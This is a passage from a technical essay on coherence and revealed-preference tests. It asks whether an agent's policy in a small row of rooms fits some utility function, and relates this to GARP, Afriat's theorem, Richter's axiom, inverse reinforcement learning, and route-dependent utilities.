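A policy is strictly rationalisable if it is optimal for some utility that gives every final state a different value. This is possible if and only if the policy's preference graph has no cycle. States in a cycle must have equal values, so a cycle rules out such a utility. If there is no cycle, each group has one member, and the same sort gives each state a different value. In the row of rooms, an agent that always heads for A and then stays there meets this condition at every horizon, because every arrow in its graph runs from a room nearer to A to a room further away.

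You can find a final state's linked group by hand by listing every state you reach by following the arrows forwards from it, then every state you reach by following them backwards. The group is the starting state plus every state on both lists. All final states form one group exactly when both lists, made from any one starting state, include every other state. For larger problems, standard algorithms find all the groups in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of arrows.

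The one-step comparisons described earlier give the same linked groups as comparisons with whole reachable sets, because the groups depend only on chains and the one-step comparisons preserve every chain.

### The verdicts on P and Q

Under P with one step left, the arrows are B over A, A over B, A over C, D over B and D over C. From A, the arrows lead forwards to B and C, and backwards to B and D. Only B is in both lists, so A and B form a group, while C and D are each on their own. D is preferred to B, and A to C.

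With two steps left, the new arrow B over D forms a reversal with D over B, so D joins the group of A and B. C stays outside because no arrow leads out of C. Longer horizons add only one arrow, A over D, which is within the group.

| Policy | Horizon | Linked groups | Condition on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | {D}, {A, B}, {C} | v(D) ≥ v(A) = v(B) ≥ v(C) |
| P | 2 or more | {A, B, D}, {C} | v(A) = v(B) = v(D) ≥ v(C) |
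| Q | 1 or more | {A, B, C, D} | v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = v(D) |

With a horizon of one, P leaves three values free. Only their order matters, so three non-constant rankings fit: D above A and B, with C last; D level with A and B, and all three above C; or D alone on top, with the other three level. With a longer horizon, only the ranking that puts C below everything else still fits. P is rationalisable at every horizon, but never strictly, because it always contains the reversal between A and B.

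We can confirm by backward recursion that the remaining ranking fits. Let v be 1 in A, B and D and 0 in C, and let the horizon be two.

| Room | Time 2 (final utility) | Time 1 | Time 0 | P moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | D |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | D |

At time 1, an agent in any room can reach a room worth 1 in one step, so every entry in that column is 1. Every move at time 0 therefore leads to a room with V = 1, so the entries for time 0 are also 1 and no move at that time can be a mistake. At time 1 the only possible mistake is to end in C, which P never does. Adding more steps only adds more columns of 1s, so the same utility fits at any horizon.

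By contrast, the ranking v(D) = 2, v(A) = v(B) = 1 and v(C) = 0 fits P only when one step remains. At time 1 the best attainable values are 1 in A and B and 2 in C and D. An agent in B at time 0 could therefore move to C, where V = 2, and then to D, but P moves it to A, where V = 1. This is P's only suboptimal move for this utility, and it occurs in room B with two steps left, where P reveals a preference for B over D.

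Q has no surviving ranking at any horizon. Following the arrows forwards from A leads to B and C, and then from C to D. Following them backwards from A leads to B, then D, then C. The arrows from a single step are enough to reach every room in both directions, and later steps can't remove arrows. P and Q differ only in what the agent does in D, but that difference closes the cycle. With one step left, the only arrow between C and D under P is D over C. Q adds the reverse arrow, C over D, by sending the agent from D to C.

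### Two treatments of ties

All of these verdicts allow the agent to break ties as it likes. Under the stricter rule in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, which requires an agent to randomise at ties, every choice made by an agent that never randomises reveals a strict preference. For the cookie trader the inequalities become

v(cookie) > v(pizza) > v(carrot) > v(cookie),

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. Under the strict rule a cycle is a contradiction and no utility fits the policy, not even a constant one. An agent with constant utility would be indifferent between all its options and would have to randomise everywhere. When the agent may break ties freely, the same cycle means only that the three items have equal value. Whether the agent is really indifferent between them is a separate question.

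The strict rule excludes constant utility without a separate stipulation, but it also discards information. It rejects both P and Q because of the reversal between A and B, even though P consistently avoids ending in C and Q avoids nothing. It also counts ties between routes to the same room, so it rejects even an agent that always heads for A and stays there, although that agent's choices between final states fit a ranking without ties.

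A compromise is to require strict preferences only between different final states and ignore ties between routes to the same final state. A policy meets this requirement if and only if its graph has no cycle, so the requirement is equivalent to strict rationalisability. The agent that heads for A meets it, but P still fails.

Economists draw a similar distinction between utilities that may have ties and utilities that cannot. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe both GARP and a stricter condition, the strong axiom (SARP). GARP allows several affordable bundles of goods to tie for best. SARP rules out any cycle between different bundles, and a consumer's purchases satisfy it exactly when they fit some well-behaved utility function under which every budget has a single best bundle.

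Another way to handle ties is to start from a set of policies instead of a single one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does this for rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches next. If different policies in the set choose different options in the same state, those options count as equally good. An available option that no policy in the set chooses counts as strictly worse than the chosen ones. The thesis calls the resulting preferences coherent if some reward function satisfies all the equalities and strict inequalities. It proves that they are coherent when the set contains every optimal policy for some reward function. In its example of an incoherent set, the policies' choices make option A strictly better than option B in one state and B strictly better than A in others.

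With one step left in the row of rooms, there are 36 policies, since the agent has two options in A, three in B, three in C and two in D. Four of them are optimal for the utility with v(D) = 2, v(A) = v(B) = 1 and v(C) = 0. In all four, the agent ends in D if it starts in C or D. The policies differ only in whether it ends in A or B when it starts in each of those two rooms. P is one of the four. Someone who knew the whole set could conclude that v(D) > v(A) = v(B) > v(C), but P alone implies only that v(D) ≥ v(A) = v(B) ≥ v(C).

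The method needs the complete set of optimal policies. Applied to P alone, it would treat every option that P passes up as strictly worse, so A would be strictly better than B and B strictly better than A. The thesis gives a partial check for completeness. Any policy that follows one optimal policy in some states and another in the rest is also optimal, so a complete set must contain every such mixture. If one of the four policies above is removed, the remaining three fail this check, because two of them can be mixed to produce the missing one.

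## The same test in economics: when choices fit a utility function

Economists have studied versions of this test since the 1930s, applying it to shoppers instead of policies. They record what someone buys at different prices, draw an arrow from each purchase to everything else the shopper could have afforded, and look for cycles. The arrows work as they do in the preference graph, but economists also assume that shoppers want more of at least one good, which changes what a cycle implies.

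### From pairs to chains

Paul Samuelson first drew such comparisons in 1938, for consumers choosing bundles of goods, according to Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Write x S y if the consumer bought x when a different bundle y was affordable. Samuelson's condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that the consumer never makes the opposite choice:

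if x S y, then not y S x.

A consumer who violates the weak axiom has bought x when y was affordable and y when x was affordable. In a preference graph this is a reversal, so the axiom corresponds to having no reversals.

The cookie trader showed that longer cycles can exist without any reversals, and the same thing can happen in a shop. Suppose a shopper has 2 to spend each day, and the shop sells carrots, pizza and cookies by weight at these prices per kilo:

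| Day | Carrots | Pizza | Cookies | The shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | a kilo of carrots |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | a kilo of pizza |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | a kilo of cookies |

On day 1 the shopper chose carrots over a kilo of cookies, on day 2 pizza over a kilo of carrots, and on day 3 cookies over a kilo of pizza. Each day the third food was too expensive. The shopper chooses between each pair of foods only once, so the weak axiom holds, but the choices form a cycle: carrots S cookies, cookies S pizza and pizza S carrots.

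The *strong axiom* rules out such chains, whatever their length. There must be no sequence of bundles with

x₁ S x₂ S … S x_K S x₁.

The HET Website's *Hendrik S. Houthakker, 1924-2008* traces this axiom to a 1950 article by the Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker. The axiom guarantees a utility function with a single best bundle for every budget. Dziewulski and colleagues add that this function can be continuous, strictly increasing in every good and strictly concave, meaning that any mixture of two different bundles is worth more than the corresponding average of their values.

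The weak axiom guarantees less. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that it corresponds to what they call a maximin rationalisation, in which each pairwise choice has its own "local" utility function. They warn that the usual methods of recovering a consumer's preferences may then reveal little.

If the chooser faces enough different sets of options, the two axioms are equivalent, a result that the encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* credits to Kenneth Arrow. To see why, suppose the cookie trader also had to choose among all three items at once. If it took the carrot, it would be choosing carrot over pizza, after earlier choosing pizza over carrot. Taking either of the other items would also reverse an earlier choice, so the cycle of length three would lead to a reversal whichever item it took.

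### Reachable sets as menus

Neither axiom really needs prices. Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, worked with arbitrary *menus*, which can be any sets of options at all, and allowed the chooser to accept several options from the same menu. Write x R y if the chooser accepts x from some menu that contains y, and x P y if the chooser accepts x and rejects y from the same menu. Richter's *congruence axiom* is that there is no sequence with

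x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K and x_K P x₁.

He proved that choices satisfy this axiom if and only if some preference ranking rates exactly the accepted options as best in each menu.

A policy also gives choices from menus. For an agent in state s at time t, the menu is the reachable set and the choice is F(s, t), the final state where the policy ends. The preference graph then has an arrow from x to y exactly when x S y. The graph therefore has no cycles exactly when these choices satisfy the strong axiom, which guarantees a utility function that fits them and gives every final state a different value. Only the shape of the economists' utility function doesn't carry over, because no room is a mixture of A and B.

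Richter's axiom is a worse match, partly because different rooms can have the same menu. With two steps left, an agent in either B or C can reach all four rooms. If it follows P, it ends in B when it starts from B, and in D when it starts from C. When a consumer buys different bundles at the same prices, Nishimura and colleagues treat all the bundles as choices from one budget. If we do the same here, both B and D count as P's choices from the menu of all four rooms.

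Suppose an agent always stays where it is, in a world where it can move from any state to any other. Until time runs out, its menu is always the full set of states, and it chooses each state when it is already there. It never rejects a state, so it satisfies Richter's axiom, and the ranking that explains its choices is complete indifference. The agent satisfies the axiom even though it is optimal only for constant utility. P violates the axiom even though it is rationalisable. With one step left, P ends in B when its menu is {A, B} and in A when its menu is {A, B, C}, so A and B would each have to be strictly better than the other.

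The conditions give five different patterns of results for the agents discussed so far:

| Agent | No reversals | No cycles | Fits a non-constant utility | Satisfies Richter's axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for A and stays there | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Policy P | no | no | yes | no |
| Policy Q | no | no | no | no |
| Cookie trader with one step left | yes | no | no | no |
| Stays put in a world where it can go anywhere | no | no | no | yes |

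Richter's axiom differs from the test for policies because it treats every rejected option as strictly worse than the chosen one. Nishimura and colleagues recommend this assumption when there is good reason to believe it. A policy gives no such reason, since the agent may be choosing between equally good options.

Reachable sets also differ from the menus that economists usually study. An experimenter can offer a person any menu, but the doors determine which menus an agent faces. Only nine of the fifteen non-empty sets of rooms are ever reachable sets. Of the six pairs, only {A, B} and {C, D} appear. The agent never has to choose between just A and C, for example, so we can't rely on having enough menus to guarantee that every cycle implies a reversal.

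The menus are also nested, since the states the agent can reach after a move are a subset of those it could reach before. A shopper could buy tea when coffee and milk are also available, then buy coffee instead once the milk has sold out. A policy can't change its choice like this along its own route, because its choice from each menu on the route is the state where the route ends.

That guarantee does not hold off the route. When P is in room B with two steps left, it can reach every room, and it moves to A and then back to B. If it stayed in B for the first step instead, its menu would shrink to {A, B, C}, and it would end in A even though B was still available.

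Nesting also means that the last move limits all earlier choices. An agent with two steps left ends wherever it would end from the next room with one step left. So if the last move never leads to a particular room, the agent never ends there when it has more steps either. Under P, the last move never leads to C, so the same utility, 0 in C and 1 elsewhere, fits at every horizon. A shopper's purchases on one day don't limit their purchases on another day in this way.

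### Afriat's theorem

The strong axiom is too strict for a shopper who is sometimes indifferent and breaks ties differently on different days. Sydney Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964; journal version 1967) gives a condition that allows such ties and shows how to build a utility function from the purchases.

Suppose the consumer buys the bundle x_t at prices p_t, and write p_t · y for the cost of a bundle y at those prices. In this setting, R and P compare costs:

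x_t R y if p_t · y ≤ p_t · x_t,

x_t P y if p_t · y < p_t · x_t.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) is that there is no sequence with

x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K and x_K P x₁.

This has the same form as Richter's axiom, but P now means that the consumer passed up something cheaper. The name GARP comes from *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982), which uses a condition equivalent to Afriat's. Varian showed how to test purchases, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for the utility function.

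Afriat's theorem is that, for any finite set of purchases at positive prices, three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each for every purchase, such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. The purchases maximise some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function.

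In the inequalities, u_t is the utility of the bundle bought at time t, and λ_t is roughly the extra utility one more unit of money would have given at that time. The term p_t · (x_s − x_t) is how much more x_s would have cost than x_t. If x_s would have cost less, its utility must be lower by at least λ_t times the saving.

A solution to the inequalities gives a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t).

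To see that it fits, take any bundle y that the consumer could have afforded at time t. Then p_t · (y − x_t) is zero or negative, so U(y) is at most u_t. The inequalities ensure that U(x_t) is at least u_t, so y is no better than what the consumer bought.

Take two goods and two budgets of 4. At prices (1, 2), a buyer takes the bundle (0, 2), which is two units of the second good. At prices (2, 1), the same buyer takes (2, 0). Each time, the purchase costs 4 and the other bundle would have cost 2. Each bundle therefore has P over the other, so the purchases violate GARP. If x₁ is the first purchase and x₂ the second, Afriat's inequalities are

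u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

The conflict is also easy to see without the inequalities. At prices (1, 2), the buyer could have had (2, 1) for 4. This bundle contains everything in (2, 0) plus a unit of the second good. If utility rises with quantity, then

U(0, 2) ≥ U(2, 1) > U(2, 0).

At prices (2, 1), the buyer could have had (1, 2) for 4, so in the same way

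U(2, 0) ≥ U(1, 2) > U(0, 2).

No utility function can satisfy both lines.

Now suppose instead that the buyer spends all the money on the cheaper good, taking (4, 0) at the first prices and (0, 4) at the second. Neither bundle is affordable when the buyer takes the other, so GARP holds. The inequalities have the solution u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and for a bundle (a, b) the formula gives

U(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b) − 4.

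Both purchases have utility 0. Every affordable bundle has a + 2b ≤ 4 at the first prices and 2a + b ≤ 4 at the second, so the buyer could not have got a utility above 0 at either set of prices.

The proof of Afriat's theorem in the survey by Dziewulski and colleagues resembles the construction for linked groups. It sorts purchases by the length of the longest chain of strictly better purchases above them and gives all purchases at the same level the same u_t. It then uses the prices to find suitable λ_t, a step that has no counterpart in the rooms.

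*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* gives two ways to test whether N purchases satisfy GARP. One finds all the chains in a number of operations proportional to N³, and the other solves a linear programme with about N² constraints and 2N variables.

### What "more is better" adds

The buyer who took (0, 2) and (2, 0) fails the test only because economists rule out constant utility, usually by assuming *local nonsatiation*. This means that for every bundle, the consumer strictly prefers some other bundle arbitrarily close to it.

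Under local nonsatiation, the bundle a buyer chooses is strictly better than any cheaper alternative. At prices (1, 2), the bundle (2, 0) costs 2 and the buyer has 4, so every bundle close enough to (2, 0) is affordable. By local nonsatiation, one of these is strictly better than (2, 0). The buyer chose (0, 2) when that better bundle was affordable, so (0, 2) is at least as good as that bundle and therefore strictly better than (2, 0). The second purchase implies the opposite, which is a contradiction.

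Local nonsatiation does not require the consumer to want more of every good. But Dziewulski and colleagues note that any finite set of purchases that fits a locally nonsatiated preference also fits a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function. So no finite record of purchases could show that a consumer has a locally nonsatiated preference but not a utility function of this kind.

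We make no such assumption about the four rooms. No room is slightly better than A, and ending in B leaves no money left over to spend. So a reversal between rooms forces their values to be equal instead of producing a contradiction. If we applied GARP to the preference graph, with the arrows as R and no strict relation P, every policy would pass, including Q.

Shoppers can be in the same position when goods are indivisible. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a consumer can buy only whole units of two goods. At prices (3, 2) the consumer spends 3 on one unit of the first good, and at prices (2, 3) spends 3 on one unit of the second. Each time the other good would have cost 2, so the purchases violate GARP. They are still optimal for a utility function that counts the total number of units, because the consumer can never afford two units with 3 to spend. Any utility function that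 makes both purchases optimal must value the two goods equally, just as with the two rooms. The consumer wastes one unit of money each time, but saving it would not have bought another unit of either good.

Dziewulski and colleagues describe a result by Polisson and Quah that removes this exception. If the consumer can also buy some divisible good and always wants more of it, wasting money means giving up some of that good. Choices that maximise overall utility must then satisfy GARP, even if the economist never observes how much of the divisible good the consumer buys.

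Nishimura and colleagues extend this idea to any collection of menus. They start with a *dominance order*, a list of comparisons that everyone is assumed to agree on, such as "the same goods plus an extra apple are strictly better". In their test, each revealed preference and each comparison in the dominance order is an arrow between two options. The choices fit a ranking that respects the dominance order if and only if no cycle of arrows contains a strict comparison from that order. When the choices are purchases from ordinary budgets and more of any good counts as better, this condition is GARP.

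In these terms, a policy is rationalisable if and only if we can add "x is strictly better than y" to the graph for at least one pair of final states x and y without creating a cycle. Any non-constant utility that fits the policy gives us such a pair. Conversely, if we can add the comparison without creating a cycle, some utility fits the policy and ranks x above y, so it isn't constant. Economists assume particular strict comparisons and check whether the choices contradict them, whereas with final states we check whether any strict comparison at all is compatible with the choices.

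The four rooms have twelve possible comparisons of this kind. Three are compatible under P with a horizon of two or more (A, B or D could be strictly better than C), and none are compatible under Q.

### Charging for moves

A reversal becomes a contradiction in the rooms too if moving has a cost that the agent is known to dislike. Suppose the two-state agent has ten coins and one step left, and going through the door costs one coin. Its outcome is now a room together with a number of coins. In A it could keep ten coins by staying, but it moves to B and ends with nine. In B it could also keep ten coins, but it moves to A and ends with nine. If more coins are strictly better in either room, then

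v(B, 9) ≥ v(A, 10) > v(A, 9) ≥ v(B, 10) > v(B, 9).

The first and third comparisons come from the agent's choices, and the other two come from the assumption about coins. Since the chain would make v(B, 9) greater than itself, no utility function fits these choices, whether constant or not. The size of the fee doesn't matter. Taxi fares play the same role as the fee in Omohundro's story of the traveller who keeps circling between three cities.

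The contradiction depends on assuming that the agent dislikes paying. If we count the coins as part of the outcome but assume nothing about their value, the agent passes the test. The only arrows then go from (B, 9) to (A, 10) and from (A, 9) to (B, 10), which form no cycle. A utility of 1 for ending with nine coins and 0 for ending with ten fits both choices, as it would if the agent enjoyed spending money. Adding costs to the description of an outcome can therefore make the test easier to pass, unless we also say which costs are bad.

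### Using the theorems to train language models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using results like Afriat's to evaluate and train language models. Existing studies often check a few selected properties of rational choice. But if a model's recorded choices satisfy GARP, some increasing utility function fits them all, so they would pass any other test of utility maximisation. Checking GARP requires only the model's own answers, not human feedback or examples of correct choices.

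The procedure generates artificial shopping problems with varying prices and incomes. The model divides each budget among the goods, and a program computes a penalty based on how far the model's answers are from satisfying GARP. Developers could report this penalty as a test result or train the model to reduce it. Andrews describes similar penalties for inconsistent probabilities and for choices under uncertainty.

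As with the restarted agents discussed earlier, the result depends on which choices one compares. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a household shopper, and requiring consistency only within that role. If the model answers the same problem differently when the wording changes, that still counts as inconsistency.

The shopping test also assumes that more is better. A model that was indifferent between all bundles and divided its budget at random would probably get a penalty, even though a constant utility function fits its choices. Training to reduce the penalty would push the model towards having some preference between goods, but not towards any particular preference.

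A model can satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and utility function are both terrible, so Andrews presents the penalties as an addition to other forms of training and evaluation. For example, a model that spent a family's whole grocery budget on salt, whatever the prices, would incur no penalty, because its purchases would fit a utility function that values salt far above any other food.

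## Choosing what utility may depend on

Our conclusions so far all assume that the agent cares only about where it ends. If utility may depend on more than that, some of the policies that failed become optimal for some utility function, and with enough freedom all of them do. We can loosen the assumption in stages, starting with rewards for being in particular rooms and finishing with a utility that depends on the agent's whole route.

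### Rewards for being in a room

Most work on inferring rewards supposes that the agent never stops and earns a reward R(s) each time it is in state s. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. For this setting Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, P_a for the matrix when it takes action a everywhere, and I for the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when

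(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value V(s) of each state, the total discounted reward the agent collects from there under its policy. So the inequality requires the next state under the policy's action to have at least as high a value as the next state under any other action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that these constraints are linear in R, which makes them easy to check by computer. According to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they hold strictly if and only if the policy is the only optimal one.

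The two-state swapping agent does no better here than before. Its values satisfy V(A) = R(A) + γV(B) and V(B) = R(B) + γV(A), and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

V(A) − V(B) = (R(A) − R(B)) / (1 + γ).

As before, the agent's two moves force V(A) = V(B), so the two rewards are equal as well, whatever the discount factor.

Policies P and Q use the same rule at every step, so this test applies to them too. Q moves back and forth between A and B, and between C and D, which requires V(A) = V(B) and V(C) = V(D). Its choices in B and C also require V(A) ≥ V(C) and V(D) ≥ V(B). All four values must therefore be equal, so Q is optimal only if the reward is constant.

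P still passes, and with more room than before. Its swapping forces A and B to have the same reward, which we can call a. If c and d are the rewards in C and D, the other inequalities reduce to

γd + (1 − γ)c ≤ a ≤ d.

With a discount factor of 0.9, c = 0 and d = 1, the reward in A and B can be anything from 0.9 to 1. Under final-state utility, P's choices with two or more steps left required A, B and D to have equal utility. With discounted rewards, D can be slightly better than A and B, because an agent in B would have to spend a step in C, earning nothing, to reach D.

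To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell look for one that makes the policy's action better than the next-best action by the largest possible margin. For the swapping agent, that margin is zero.

### Sooner against later

Discounting can also make a policy optimal despite an apparent preference reversal. Suppose a corridor of five rooms has a prize X at one end and a prize Y at the other. The run ends when the agent reaches a prize, and the agent earns nothing else. An agent that always goes to the nearer prize takes X when X is one step away and Y is three, but takes Y when the distances are swapped.

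If utility depends only on which prize the agent gets, and it has time to reach either, this is a reversal and the two prizes must be worth the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two choices require only that

0.9 v(X) ≥ 0.9³ v(Y) and 0.9 v(Y) ≥ 0.9³ v(X).

If both prizes have positive value, v(X)/v(Y) can be anything from 0.81 to about 1.23. The values can't both be negative, because an agent that disliked both prizes would take the further one to delay reaching it.

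The discount factor determines the width of this range. At 0.99 the ratio must lie between about 0.98 and 1.02, and at 0.5 it can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 4. An observer who is free to choose the discount factor can fit any two positive values by assuming the agent is impatient enough. But impatience explains a reversal only when the delays differ. If the agent chose X from one room and Y from another, and both prizes were two steps away each time, the prizes would have to be equal in value at every discount factor above zero.

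### Rewards for rooms and rewards for moves

A discount factor shrinks all rewards at the same steady rate. Suppose instead that the reward for being in a room can change in any way from one step to the next. Final-state utility is then a special case in which rewards are zero until the end.

The swapping agent still fails. Liking B at odd times and A at even times would explain why it goes from A to B and back, but not why it leaves B just before an odd time. Since it swaps rooms wherever it is, its last move forces the final rewards for A and B to be equal. The last move is then worth the same from either room, so the move before it forces the rewards to be equal one step earlier, and so on back to the first move. The same argument shows that Q fails too, because its one-step choices link all four rooms at every time.

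P now faces fewer constraints, because only conflicts between choices made at the same time count. With a horizon of two and final rewards of 2 in D, 1 in A and B, and 0 in C, P was not optimal under final-state utility, because an agent in B at time 0 should have headed for D. If being in A or B at time 1 also earns a reward of 1, P's route from B through A and back to B earns 1 + 1, the same total as going through C to D, and P becomes optimal.

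If rewards can depend on moves, any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. For example, the swapping agent is optimal if it earns 1 each time it goes through the door and 0 each time it stays. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a general method for any policy that depends only on the current state, which is to assign a reward of +1 to the policy's action and −1 to any other.

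Shah's construction assigns 1 to each action that follows the policy and 0 to any other action. It also works for policies that depend on the whole history so far. Over ten steps, following the policy throughout totals 10, and departing from it at any step totals at most 9.

The recipe needs a small change if some moves end the run early. Suppose the policy is to leave the building at once, which ends the run with a total of 1. An agent that stayed inside for the first step would get nothing for that step, but could then get 1 for each of the nine remaining steps by doing what the policy prescribes after that start, for a total of 9. The change is to give no reward after the agent first deviates from the policy.

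Wentworth gives another construction in a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, starting from values instead of from a policy. Choose any numbers V(x, t) for the states at each time, with V(x, T) equal to the final utility. Then pay the agent, for moving from x at time t to x′ at time t + 1,

u(t, x, x′) = V(x, t) − V(x′, t + 1).

(Wentworth's equation has the opposite sign, which doesn't match his definition of V.) By induction backwards from the last step, V(x, t) is then the best total the agent can get from x at time t. So any table of values, even one that violates Bellman's recursion for final-state utility, is correct for some set of step rewards.

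However, these rewards can't explain why the agent does one thing instead of another, because they make every policy optimal. The intermediate values cancel along any route, so the agent's total is always V(x, 0), where x is the starting room. Such rewards can look very uneven and still be trivial in Skalse and Abate's sense, so excluding constant rewards isn't enough once moves can earn rewards. To favour a particular policy, one has to subtract something from the reward for each move that the policy doesn't make.

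*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a result in which the formula itself contains such a penalty. It concerns agents that value randomness in their choices as well as reward, so they make every move with some positive probability. For any such policy π and any numbers ν for the states at each time, with zeros at the end, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and gives the states those values:

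r(t, s, a) = log π(a | s, t) + ν(s, t) − γ × (the average of ν over the next states at t + 1).

The last two terms are Wentworth's difference, with a discount factor and an average over random outcomes added. The logarithm is a larger penalty for rarer moves. For an agent that swaps rooms nine times out of ten, setting every ν to zero gives a reward of about −0.11 for swapping and −2.30 for staying. Any other choice of ν gives another reward that fits the same behaviour equally well.

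Wentworth accepts that a utility of this kind exists for any behaviour, but he replies that the test has content only over stretches of time in which the agent gains no utility. He draws an analogy with physics. For any electric field, some arrangement of charges can produce it, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges, and we can check whether a field is one of these without knowing where the charges are.

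In the rooms example, suppose P runs for ten steps and its moves can earn any rewards during the first eight but nothing during the last two. The last two steps force v(A) = v(B) = v(D) ≥ v(C), the same condition as if the agent had earned nothing throughout. Rewards in the first eight steps can explain any move made during those steps, but they can't change this condition. Similarly, if the swapping agent earns nothing for its last move, it must be indifferent between ending in A and ending in B, whatever it earned for earlier moves.

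So a failed test rules out the possibility that the agent cares only about reaching some later goal. The agent may still care about the steps themselves.

### States that record the route

One can also keep utility a function of the final state and include more information in the description of that state, instead of adding rewards along the way. In the earlier example of a building with two entrances and two prize rooms, the agent goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door. These choices are a preference reversal only if the description of the final state omits which door the agent used.

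The commenter who proposed the example lets utility depend on the door and adds a bonus of 3 for going straight ahead, which leads to room A from the front door and room B from the side door. If room A is otherwise worth 6 and room B 5, then at the front door room A is worth 9 and room B 5, while at the side door room A is worth 6 and room B 8. Going straight ahead is therefore strictly optimal at both doors, and the same holds for any bonus greater than the difference in value between the rooms.

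If we record the whole route, no two routes lead to the same state, so the map becomes a tree. In a tree, every policy is strictly rationalisable. We can show this by giving each final state a value of minus the number of times the route to it departs from the policy. From any point in the tree, following the policy adds no departures, while reaching any other final state adds at least one. The policy therefore always leads to the single best final state within reach. Final states with equal numbers of departures never tie for best, so we can alter their values slightly to remove the remaining ties.

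With a horizon of two, the row of rooms has four possible final states but 26 two-step routes. Suppose the utility of a route is 0 minus the number of steps that depart from Q. The four routes that follow Q throughout are then worth 0, the twelve that depart once are worth −1, and the ten that depart twice are worth −2. Q is strictly optimal for this utility. If utility may depend only on the final room, Q is optimal only when all four rooms have the same utility.

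A policy can therefore fail the test only if different routes lead to the same final state. Steve Byrnes, the commenter who first pointed out that the theorem does not constrain policies in trees, also considered whether the real world is a tree. The known laws of physics never destroy information, so in principle the exact state of the world in 2050 records everything that anyone did before then. One could then express a preference for never using one's little finger as a preference about the state of the world in 2050, using an extremely long list of conditions on the speeds of air molecules.

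Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality, because real routes do merge as far as anyone can measure. Someone who cares about what is written in a history ledger on 1 January 2050 can do whatever they like for 25 years, then break in and change the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, he would say that the person really cares about the route, and that the ledger is just a way of building an agent with such preferences. Wentworth added that nobody can observe the exact microscopic state, so a test based on that state would have to handle an agent that is uncertain about which state it is in.

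An agent can also stop routes from merging by keeping notes. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) discuss the well-known philosophical example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to find his way to a museum. They argue that intelligent behaviour includes arranging the world so that the present situation contains everything that matters for the future, when it doesn't already. (By "coherence" they mean a good fit between an agent and its surroundings, not consistent choice.) In the building with two entrances, an agent that wrote down which door it used would end in a different physical state for each door. Whether its choices conflict would then depend on whether the observer counts the notebook as part of the outcome.

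### What could justify a restriction

If outcomes are described in enough detail, any policy is optimal for some utility function. A failed test of optimality is therefore informative only if there is a reason to use a coarser description. Economists and philosophers encountered this problem long before it came up for sequential decisions.

Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), describes a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket. If it contains one apple, the guest politely takes nothing, and if it contains two, the guest takes one. If we record only what the guest takes, these choices look inconsistent, because adding a second apple reverses the choice between an apple and nothing. But taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Sen concludes that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to the chooser's aims, values or manners.

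P's choices between A and B have this form. With one step left, P chooses B when only A and B are available, but A when C is also available. If ending in A were impolite when C is unavailable, P's choices would be no more inconsistent than the guest's. We treat them as a reversal because we assumed that A is the same outcome whatever else was available.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposes a rule for when such assumptions are legitimate: we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle of length three with no reversals,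 like the cookie trader's. Maurice can break the cycle by distinguishing staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. Broome's rule allows this distinction if it can be rational to care about cowardice of this kind.

The rule stops people from excusing every cycle by inventing distinctions, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, which a purely behavioural test can't supply. For the cookie trader, we would have to decide whether it is reasonable to value a cookie bought with a pizza differently from a cookie the trader had from the start.

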